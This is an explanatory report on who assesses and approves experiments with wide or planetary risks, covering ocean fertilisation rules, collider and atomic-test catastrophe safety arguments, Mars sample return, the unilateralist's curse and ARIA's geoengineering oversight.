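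A full EIA is necessary only if screening gives reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. LOHAFEX would probably have needed screening because its effects were uncertain, but perhaps not a full EIA. The London framework, by contrast, would have required it to go through every step.

If the government decides against a full EIA, it must publish the information behind that decision on the treaty's online clearing house. Other parties then have 40 days to register their views. The government must consider any concerns but can keep to its decision. If it does carry out an EIA, it publishes a draft and consults the public and the states most likely to be affected. The treaty's Scientific and Technical Body can also comment on the draft once the parties have elected its members, which they do at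 a conference due within a year of the treaty's entry into force.

The government with control over the activity then decides whether to allow it. It must be satisfied that it has made all reasonable efforts to prevent significant adverse impacts, and it must publish the decision with any conditions. Some states wanted an international body to share in the decision, but the final text gives other parties and the scientific body no veto.

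Except for its rules on marine genetic resources, the treaty also does not apply to ships that a party owns or operates and uses only for non-commercial government service. The party must only ensure that these ships operate consistently with the treaty as far as is reasonable and practicable. The German government owns *Polarstern*, so a second LOHAFEX on that ship could fall under this exception, while a start-up's experiment on a chartered ship would not.

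A government can skip screening and assessment under the treaty if it has already made an equivalent assessment under another agreement. A sponsor of an iron experiment might therefore have to follow only the London procedure. OSPAR suggests that the treaty's parties could adopt the London frameworks as their own standards. PortNews reports that the parties to the London treaties agreed in October 2026 to study how the two regimes fit together.

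### When the sponsor writes the assessment

In all these procedures, the sponsor, which wants the experiment to go ahead, usually writes the first assessment or pays a consultant to write it. OSPAR reports that some ocean projects sell carbon credits in advance, which gives the company a financial interest in the results as well as in the approval. Such a company might be too optimistic about both safety and how much carbon its method stores.

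Letting the sponsor assess its own experiment is usually defended on the grounds that the sponsor knows the most and ought to bear the cost. An outside assessor would have to ask the sponsor for details of the design, and in a small field many of the qualified specialists may be taking part in the experiment. The London framework therefore lets the sponsor supply the evidence, but governments should verify the main assumptions behind it and publish the peer review of successful proposals. According to IMO, the parties also adopted an arrangement in 2014 for consulting independent international experts. Governments are supposed to consider their advice but need not follow it.

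LOHAFEX shows that outside reviewers can work quickly, but also that peer review does not remove a conflict of interest. The research ministry that chose the reviewers and made the decision was also the Alfred Wegener Institute's main funder. The environment ministry, which had no such stake, could only object. A government that funds an experiment can be as partial as a company, so it would be better for an agency with no stake in the project to choose the reviewers and bill the sponsor.

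Regulators can also compare a sponsor's impact hypothesis with what monitoring finds. If the sponsor repeatedly forecasts too little harm, they can trust its next assessment less. This works for an institute that applies to run experiments every few years, but not for a company that plans a single trial or for an experiment whose first failure would be irreversible.

### Effects of the later use

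An accurate assessment of one trial can also leave out the most important effects. The 2010 framework includes the cumulative effects of repeated or neighbouring experiments, but not those of a commercial industry that might follow a successful trial. OSPAR expects the risks to rise faster than the scale of use. It cites an estimate, via the campaigning website Geoengineering Monitor, that removing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by adding alkaline substances to the sea would need about 1,800 large plants and leave roughly 20 billion tonnes of solid by-products annually.

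Researchers can reply that a deployment may never happen, and that they would have to invent its details to assess it. The LOHAFEX experiment supports this argument. Its results made large-scale use of iron in those waters less attractive, and having to study full deployment first would have delayed those results.

An American court dealt with a similar argument in 1973. The US Atomic Energy Commission was developing a new kind of nuclear reactor, the fast breeder. It wanted to assess each test facility separately and leave the effects of commercial reactors until later. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the commission had to assess the whole programme, because by the time the reactors were ready it would have spent too much money for an assessment to change anything. The judges proposed four questions for deciding when such a study is due:

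- How likely is the technology to succeed, and how soon?
- How much can anyone already know about its effects?
- How far is the research using up resources and closing off alternatives?
- How severe would the effects be?

Judged by these questions, a single expedition like LOHAFEX would not have needed a study of full-scale use, but a company that has built a plant and sold credits in advance might need one. American law has since become less favourable to this approach. In a 2025 case about a Utah railway, the Supreme Court decided that an agency need not assess the effects of separate later projects, even foreseeable ones. The 1973 reasoning is therefore easier to apply where the same agency runs both the research and the deployment.

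The High Seas Treaty also provides for strategic environmental assessment, which examines a plan or programme rather than a single project. Governments must consider making such assessments but need not make them. GESAMP, a group of experts that advises the United Nations on marine pollution, is developing a framework that covers the social, economic and ethical effects of ocean interventions. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* notes that the group reviewed 27 techniques in 2019 and called for a full assessment of each before any large-scale use.

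Assessing a technique separately from its trials is fairer to researchers, because the sponsor of a small test has neither the data nor the authority to plan a global industry. But someone has to start and pay for that assessment. A court could order the Atomic Energy Commission to study the single programme it ran, whereas fifty start-ups in different countries have no common programme or sponsor.

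## Assessing a very small chance of a global disaster

The risk matrix for ocean fertilisation gives no guidance on a severe harm with a negligible probability. Physicists have faced this combination several times since the 1940s, each time because colleagues or critics suggested that an experiment might destroy the planet by a mechanism that most experts thought impossible. Particle colliders are laboratory machines, but they are relevant here because the alleged disasters would spread beyond the laboratory, and because their safety reviews are unusually detailed attempts to show that such a risk is small enough.

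### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases heat, which might set off more fusion in the surrounding air until the reaction spread around the Earth. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued against this possibility in a 1946 Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*.

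The three physicists compared how fast a heated region of air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy as radiation. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The losses were larger at every temperature, even when the physicists assumed that nitrogen reacts far more readily than anyone expected. At around 100 billion degrees, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But only a bomb far larger than any then planned could heat enough air to that temperature, and another form of energy loss would then widen the margin.

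The physicists gave no probability of disaster. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that they wanted further work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Yet Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have cancelled the test if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no basis for this figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. Compton's threshold may still show what risk he would have accepted in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to an expected loss of about 7,000 lives.

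### Strange matter at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After press reports that it might destroy the Earth, four physicists reviewed the possible mechanisms. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, gave most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would absorb the nuclei around it and grow until it had converted the whole planet. This could happen only if four conditions held:

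- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Lumps small enough for a collider to make survive for long enough.
- These lumps have a negative charge, so that they attract nuclei.
- Collisions between heavy nuclei can produce them.

Theory suggested that each condition was unlikely, and that RHIC was less likely to make a strangelet than earlier, lower-energy machines. But physicists could not calculate the properties of strange matter precisely, so they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei that strike iron on the Moon's surface. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ such collisions had occurred over the Moon's lifetime at or above the energy of an older Brookhaven machine. The Moon survived them, and RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

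Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in the argument that the Moon's survival under cosmic rays shows that colliders are safe. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a new particle, such as a strangelet, can come out of the collision almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, anything it creates moves at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up when it next hit a nucleus. The Moon might therefore have survived only because any strangelets created there were moving too fast to stay intact.

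"Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?" uses collisions between cosmic rays in space, a few of which are nearly head-on, to put an upper limit on the risk from the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Any slow, dangerous strangelets from these collisions would come to rest in interstellar gas, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Because a typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, the chance of a single RHIC collision making a dangerous strangelet would be below 10⁻¹⁹. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk would be less than 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or one in 50 million over ten years.

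Even this limit does not rule out a dangerous strangelet that decays fairly quickly, because it would disappear in space before it reached a star but could still do damage at RHIC. Jaffe and colleagues replied that such loopholes weaken the evidence from nature without making a dangerous strangelet any more likely, and they based their conclusion on theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, agreed that the flaws he discussed in the limits did not undermine the theoretical arguments.

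### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) changed several times before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started the machine in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, by the law professor Eric Johnson (2017), recounts these changes. In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the LHC might do so if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger at very short distances. CERN responded in a 2003 review that tiny black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.

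Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) again started with the cosmic-ray argument. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, they calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors. Cosmic rays had therefore produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth, and about a billion on the Sun. But any black holes they created, like strangelets, would have been moving much faster than those from a collider.

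Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with this difference in three steps, each of which covers the case in which the step before it fails:

1. A black hole that ordinary particles can create can also decay into ordinary particles. It should last only about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.
2. If black holes were stable after all, most would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do. Electric forces would have stopped the charged ones from cosmic rays inside the Earth, where they have done no visible harm.
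3. If they were both stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its normal strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's lifetime to consume the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, which can stop even fast ones. Astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

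The two ranges in the third step overlap, so there is no distance at which the Earth would be in danger. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. The argument holds only up to the energies they considered, so a more powerful machine needs a new analysis. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) analysed a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and ruled out stable black holes that carry a charge.

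### Whether survival is evidence

People exist only on planets that have survived, so they could not have observed anything else. This weakens the simple version of the cosmic-ray argument, which treats the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are safe. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, the survivors would still see a long, safe history.

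The solution for most scenarios is to look at objects whose destruction would not have killed the observers. The other planets, very old stars and the white dwarfs in Giddings and Mangano's argument all still exist. Vacuum decay is harder to exclude. In this scenario, empty space is not in its lowest energy state, and a violent collision creates a bubble of the lower state that expands at the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming. Jaffe and colleagues had put the chance of RHIC causing this at no more than 2 × 10⁻³⁶, because about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected the Earth. That calculation depends on treating survival as evidence.

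Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed. If catastrophes occur at an average interval of *τ*, the chance that a region survives until time *t* is e^(−*t*/*τ*). When *τ* is short, nearly all observers should live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to exclude a *τ* below 1.1 billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. They took natural collisions to be at least 1,000 times more likely than accelerators to trigger a disaster, which put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year. This limit is more than 10²⁴ times weaker than the earlier one.

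Kent disputed both steps in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. If a catastrophe can destroy a planet only after the planet has formed, a late planet is as likely as an early one to survive for a given period, so the Earth's age is not evidence about the danger. This objection holds for strangelets and asteroids but not for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the places where later planets might have formed. In the revised version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the Earth's age mainly for vacuum decay and thank Kent for finding loopholes. Kent also noted that the factor of 1,000 falls to ten under the most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year.

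### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculated risk is reliable only if the reasoning behind it is correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so P(X) is the sum of the probabilities of these two cases. Writing each as a conditional probability gives

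P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose it puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance of a serious flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. Lowering the reported risk from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore barely change the total. The formula applies to any safety case, including those for AI systems.

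One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in leading journals. They also count about 30 steps in the argument by Dar and colleagues. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of failing. Experts have made such mistakes when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

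Adding a second, independent argument helps much more than making the first one more precise. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano's three steps for this reason. But arguments about the same physics are rarely fully independent. Limits from the Moon or from white dwarfs rely on theory too, so a mistake in the theory could undermine several arguments at once.

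The weakest number in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that almost nobody knows what it should be. A faulty proof that a machine is safe does not show that the machine is dangerous. If the LHC argument failed, a disaster would still require extra dimensions, black holes that do not evaporate and some way for them to lose their charge. If the chance of this combination were one in a billion, the total risk would also be about one in a billion, the same as in the original report. The formula therefore shows that a sponsor has to defend this number as well as the one in its report, not that colliders are dangerous.

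Critics also object that the reasoning might forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out a disaster from dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two risks cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same problem under the name "Pascal's mugging", in which anyone can demand action by claiming a large enough harm. A regulator therefore needs some test of whether an alarm deserves study, such as whether it rests on a specific mechanism that competent scientists cannot dismiss at once.

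### What risk is acceptable

Kent asked how improbable a catastrophe has to be before an experiment may go ahead, a question he thought nobody had seriously examined. He calculated expected deaths by multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill. With a world population of six billion, the one in 50 million limit for RHIC allows up to 120 expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the revised review by Jaffe and colleagues, one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argued that because people usually prefer to avoid gambles with large losses, a small chance of killing everybody is at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

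He also compared the limits with ordinary safety policy. British rules for nuclear waste aimed to keep the risk of serious harm below one in a million a year, typically for events that would kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the whole world population gives a maximum risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the Earth could support ten billion people for another billion years, each living for a century, a catastrophe would also prevent 10¹⁷ future lives, and the limit would fall to 10⁻²² a year.

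Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group behind the RHIC limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. A better objection is that these figures are upper limits rather than estimates. The evidence from supernovae is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what standard theory predicts, so nobody should expect 120 deaths. Kent acknowledged this, but he rightly disputed the claim that the limits were reassuring by themselves. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew that judgement after Kent criticised it.

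Others argue that Kent ignores the benefits of research, which might include discoveries that save many lives. He accepted that these benefits could justify taking a risk, but not calling it negligible. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk would be acceptable if it were smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, roughly 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that many more people die naturally.

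A limit of 10⁻²² would be useless in practice, because nobody can make an argument with so small a chance of error. But without an agreed limit, the choice is left to whichever scientists a laboratory consults. Kent recommended that experts with no stake in an experiment help settle the limit well before it takes place. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team assess the risk while a second tries to show that the danger is real.

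### The collider lawsuits

Opponents of the LHC sued in several countries, but no court weighed the physics in detail. Johnson (2009) reports in *The Black Hole Case* that treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. The European Court of Human Rights refused to order a halt in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

In Hawaii, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, and demanded an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in 2008 because the American contribution was too small for the law to apply, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. It found that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle Wagner to sue, and that the US government did not control CERN. In the same year, Germany's Constitutional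 Court refused to hear a complaint against the German government. It held that the complainant had to explain how the experiments could cause the feared damage, even if that damage was the destruction of the Earth.

Courts can stop an activity because it might cause a disaster, even if the disaster is unlikely. In 1946 an American appeals court sided with a railway that wanted to stop coal mining under a mountain beside its track. The judges admitted that a landslide was unlikely to hit a train, but wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, this principle would forbid almost any activity, so it is a poor rule for experiments.

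Johnson proposes that judges assess the people and methods behind a safety argument, since they cannot check the physics. They could ask how settled the theory is, how likely the work is to contain mistakes, and whether its authors were biased or too ready to believe one another. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety review worked in the laboratory's own theory division. One of them, John Ellis, later called the safety reviews "a foregone conclusion", though he thought the community had a right to expect them. This is a good reason to have outsiders check their argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

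### Mars samples and the one-in-a-million target

Missions that bring back rock from Mars have an agreed numerical limit on risk, unlike colliders. The usual target is a less than one-in-a-million chance of releasing a single unsterilised Martian particle above a given size. In 2012 an expert group of the European Science Foundation set that size at 10 nanometres. Earlier plans had used 200 nanometres, about the size of the smallest free-living microbes, but the group also wanted to contain anything resembling a virus.

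The one-in-a-million figure is a conventional benchmark for a very small risk. Nobody could derive it from the harm Martian life might do, since nobody knows whether any exists. The British nuclear waste rules used the same number to protect a few people. For Mars, it limits the chance of releasing a particle rather than the chance of a disaster. A disaster would also require the particle to be alive, survive on Earth, spread and do serious harm. If the chance of all this after a release were also one in a million (an illustrative figure), the total risk would be one in a trillion (10⁻¹²).

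Engineers cannot show by testing alone that a capsule meets a target of one failure in a million landings. If it fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to five per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. They would therefore need about three million successful landings in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the capsule meets the target. Instead, they use tests and computer models to estimate how often each part might fail, then combine the results. Two barriers that each fail once in a thousand times meet the target together, but only if the same accident cannot break both.

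The design NASA developed with the European Space Agency followed this approach. A spacecraft would seal the sample container inside further containers in Mars orbit and sterilise any exposed dust. The capsule would then hit the ground in Utah without a parachute, because a parachute might fail. NASA's Genesis capsule, which carried harmless samples of the solar wind, crashed there in 2004 because a design error had put the sensors that should have triggered its parachute in backwards. A calculation based on the failure rates of correctly installed parts would not have included this mistake.

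Martian rocks also reach Earth naturally after asteroid impacts throw them into space, and collectors have found several hundred of them. But most of these rocks went through a violent launch and a long exposure to radiation, whereas a mission would deliver its samples fresh and protected. This difference weakens the comparison, much as the difference between fast and slow strangelets does, and there is no evidence comparable to that from white dwarfs to make up for it.

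NASA's rover Perseverance has filled sample tubes on Mars, but the plan to fetch them became too expensive, with estimates of up to $11 billion. In January 2026 Congress declined to fund the existing programme and provided $110 million for future Mars missions instead. As of October 2026, no funded American plan to collect the tubes is known to have replaced that programme. China plans to launch Tianwen-3 around 2028 and return at least 500 grams of Martian material around 2031.

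China's mission planners say they will follow COSPAR's non-binding rules. Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty obliges China to avoid harmful changes to the Earth's environment from extraterrestrial material, but it sets no numerical limit and provides for no outside inspection. A Chinese sample return needs approval only from China, while an American one would probably need approval under PD/NSC-25, a directive President Carter issued in 1977.

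## Who may approve an experiment

China can approve the return of Martian rock by itself, although a leak might affect every country. Dozens of governments, universities and companies could run many other experiments with planetary effects. Each would have to decide whether the risk was worth taking, and everyone else would depend on all of them deciding well.

### Why one optimist is enough

Suppose that ten groups could each run a test that would do more harm than good. All ten want what is best for the world, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging the test safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. This leaves a chance of about 40 per cent that at least one group runs the test and does the harm.

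Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, gave this problem its name. If *n* groups each have a probability *p* of misjudging a harmful test, the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that some group will run a harmful experiment approaches certainty as more groups become able to act. In one model, each group estimates the experiment's value with its own random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is below zero by the size of a typical error (one standard deviation), each group has a 16 per cent chance of thinking it positive. With four such groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent.

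The most optimistic group determines what happens, much as the bidder who most overestimates a painting's value wins the auction. This can happen even if no group is greedy or biased and their estimates are right on average. A sponsor that expects to profit makes the problem worse, because it is more likely to err in its own favour.

In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia. Many other settlers could have done the same, and it took only one who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. Scientists were still trying to control the rabbits' descendants in 1995, when the virus they were testing escaped from Wardang Island.

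A careful sponsor can allow for the unilateralist's curse by demanding stronger evidence than it would need if nobody else could act. It should suppose that it is the only one in favour and consider what the others' caution implies about its own estimate. In one version of the model, a sponsor with one possible rival should proceed only if the benefit it expects exceeds about half the typical error in such estimates. With three rivals, the expected benefit should exceed the full typical error. But the sponsor has to know roughly how many others could act, which is difficult if some of them work in secret.

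Obeying national law solves the problem within a country, but it can recur between governments. The government with the most favourable view of a test allows it, and sponsors can seek out that government.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their advice to hold back. Much progress came from people who ignored their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials who had access to them. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, makes this objection its main point. The usual reply is that people remember the mavericks who succeeded better than those who failed. The objection is also much stronger for ideas and leaks than for physical releases, because the public can reject a bad idea after it spreads, while released animals such as rabbits cannot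 be recalled.

### Vetoes and votes

Giving everybody a veto produces the opposite error. If ten groups can each block a useful test, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, somebody will block it 40 per cent of the time. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had a veto and the same error rate, a useful test would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of going ahead.

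Other rules fall between these extremes. The table applies the same 5 per cent error rate to ten groups whose mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Chance that a harmful test goes ahead | Chance that a useful test does not |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may proceed | 40% | Practically zero |
| One group decides for all | 5% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten must agree | 0.0003% | 0.006% |
| At least seven of the ten must agree | Less than 0.00001% | 0.1% |
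| All ten must agree | Practically zero | 40% |

A majority vote rarely approves a harmful test or blocks a useful one, because the result depends on the middle opinion rather than an extreme one. If a harmful test would be much worse than the loss of a useful one, it is reasonable to require a larger majority, which still blocks far fewer useful tests than a veto does.

The very small percentages hold only if the groups make mistakes independently, and experts often read the same papers and use the same models. If there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared error misleads all ten groups, a majority will approve a harmful test about 2 per cent of the time, however many groups vote. A few voters who use different methods would therefore help more than additional voters who rely on the same forecast.

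It is also unclear who should vote. A vote among those able to run the experiment is the easiest to organise, but it leaves out most of the people who would bear the risk. It also favours approval, because a country that thought the technology a bad idea may never have developed it and so would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the opposite problem, that a vote can include too many countries. If four nations agree to respect the result and a fifth intends to go ahead regardless, it seems unfair to let the fifth vote on what the other four may do. They leave these questions open.

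No existing body could put an experiment to a majority vote of states and enforce the result. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. The Security Council can bind them, but any of its five permanent members can veto a decision.

### The London Protocol's permit rule

The parties to the London Protocol came closest to an international licensing rule in October 2013, when they adopted an amendment on marine geoengineering. Under the amendment, a government may not allow anyone to place material in the sea for a listed technique unless the list provides for permits. The only technique listed is ocean fertilisation, which a government may permit only as legitimate scientific research that has passed an assessment like the one in the London framework of 2010. The parties could add other techniques later. National authorities would still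 make each decision, but under common rules.

The 2012 iron release off Haida Gwaii, the islands west of mainland British Columbia, showed why a binding rule might be useful. A company owned by the village of Old Massett carried out the release that July without a Canadian permit, after the villagers voted to pay for it. When the press reported the release in October, the leaders of the wider Haida Nation disowned it. Canadian officials searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution is known.

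Under the amendment, Canada would have had to forbid the release unless it qualified as research. A project that planned to sell carbon credits would probably not have qualified, because the London framework does not allow direct financial gain from the experiment.

The amendment is not in force because too few governments have accepted it. OSPAR counts nine: Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom and three countries outside its region. Two thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept the amendment. There were 56 parties in November 2025, so it needs 38 acceptances and is 29 short. At the average pace since 2013, getting the rest would take about four more decades. Even then, the amendment would bind only the governments that had accepted it. The United States, where many of the start-ups are based, has not ratified the Protocol.

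Few governments have openly opposed the amendment, but under the two-thirds rule, doing nothing has the same effect as refusing. Most governments have little reason to write permit laws for an activity that nobody has proposed in their waters. Some that have accepted the amendment are waiting for it to take effect internationally before they apply it at home.

National rules therefore differ widely. The Netherlands adopted the amendment's requirements in a 2018 law. Germany prohibits every kind of marine geoengineering except research on ocean fertilisation, though it is revising the law to allow research on other techniques. Britain's regulator considers each case according to its risk. After local opposition, the company Planetary Technologies withdrew its proposal for a second alkalinity trial in Cornwall until it could supply more information.

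Other governments have been more welcoming. Iceland gave the American company Running Tide a four-year permit for trials with kelp on floating buoys, which ended in 2024. OSPAR also reports that a project called SeaGen has a 49-year lease on 500 km² of sea off Antigua to test robots that sink seaweed. A lease that long looks more suited to an industry than to an experiment. OSPAR warns that trials in separate countries may be part of one global project that no single government reviews as a whole.

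### How ARIA approves an outdoor experiment

Britain's research agency ARIA has a more elaborate procedure than most governments, although it decides only whether to pay. Its programme on cooling the climate supports 22 teams, five of which plan outdoor experiments. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, an update by the programme's director, describes the stages:

1. The researchers look for suitable sites and make first contact with landowners and local authorities.
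2. They meet local communities, who can help design the experiment.
3. Independent assessors study the environmental effects and the legal position. ARIA publishes the results, and residents can ask for changes.
4. An Oversight Committee of outside experts reviews the plan and the record of local engagement.
5. ARIA's chief executive decides whether to release the money.

Every experiment must also meet ARIA's rule that its effects end within 24 hours or are reversible.

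The committee considers the scientific value of the experiment, its physical risks, the quality of local engagement and the wider consequences for society. It can refuse a plan on first review and demand changes. After the researchers resubmit the plan, the committee can only advise, and the chief executive may approve the experiment against its advice. However, overruling the committee would be embarrassing, because ARIA publishes a summary of its recommendation before any approved experiment begins, and members may criticise the decision in public.

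ARIA chose the first members and pays each of them £575 a day, whatever they recommend. A more serious concern is the link between Stardust and the chair, the climate scientist Piers Forster. ARIA (2026) discloses that Stardust agreed a contract in late 2025 with his research centre at the University of Leeds, which pays for some of his time. The researchers will study how well sunlight reflection works and its side effects, and they plan to publish both positive and negative results. But one of ARIA's five projects tests limestone and other minerals that might compete with Stardust's silica particles. Another member, Jack Stilgoe, stepped aside when ARIA considered a consultancy that employed one of his university colleagues. It would be sensible for Forster to step aside too when the committee reviews the mineral project.

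By April 2026 only one of the five experiments had begun:

| Experiment | Planned scale | Status in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thickening Arctic sea ice, Canada | Up to 1 km² at each site | Under way since early 2026 |
| Brightening clouds over the Great Barrier Reef | Up to 10 km × 10 km, six to eight hours a day for five to six weeks | Planned for later years |
| Spraying seawater, Britain | A few seconds at first, later clouds up to 10 km long | Looking for sites |
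| Electrically charging fog and clouds, Britain | About 100 m × 100 m | Looking for sites |
| Exposing mineral dust in the stratosphere, Britain or the United States | Milligrams, with no release | Looking for sites |

The Australian team has sprayed seawater over the reef before, but not yet in an ARIA-funded experiment. The first British spraying could happen in 2028, according to The Week's *Brightening clouds with salt could reduce global warming*.

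In the sea-ice experiment, two teams in Nunavut, Canada, pump seawater onto the ice in winter, where it freezes and makes the ice thicker. The thicker ice lasts for months but melts in summer, so the experiment meets ARIA's condition by being reversible. One team moved its site away from areas where seals give birth after a meeting in September 2025 with residents of Qikiqtarjuaq, who knew things about the site that the researchers did not.

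Besides ARIA's approval, the teams needed licences from the Nunavut Research Institute, and the Nunavut Impact Review Board screened their plans. The company Arctic Reflections wrote the environmental assessment of its own test and expected no significant impact. This self-assessment is weaker than the independent assessment that Symes promises for the remaining experiments, though the Nunavut board did review the plans.

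### Universities, companies and American states

No law required anyone to approve SCoPEx as geoengineering, and Harvard set up the project's advisory committee voluntarily. The researchers abandoned the project in 2024, though no licensing authority had formally refused it. Frank Keutsch, who led SCoPEx, now has £2.5 million from ARIA for his part in the mineral project, which releases nothing.

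Stardust has no public funder that could withhold money, and it writes its own safety limits. The company may have chosen strict ones, and the Leeds contract should produce some outside evidence about its particles. But Stardust can change its limits, and no outsider has to confirm that it has met them. Aviation and pollution laws still apply to its flights and can stop a dangerous aircraft or a toxic release, but the officials who enforce them would not normally ask whether the experiment is worth doing.

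Private money matters more than it used to. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing for the British Parliament, estimates that worldwide funding for research on solar geoengineering totalled about $340 million between 2007 and 2025, half of it public. Companies and philanthropists provided more than $60 million in 2025. As more sponsors can pay for their own experiments, the number of parties able to act alone (*n* in the formula for the unilateralist's curse) rises, and funders' conditions apply to a smaller share of the field.

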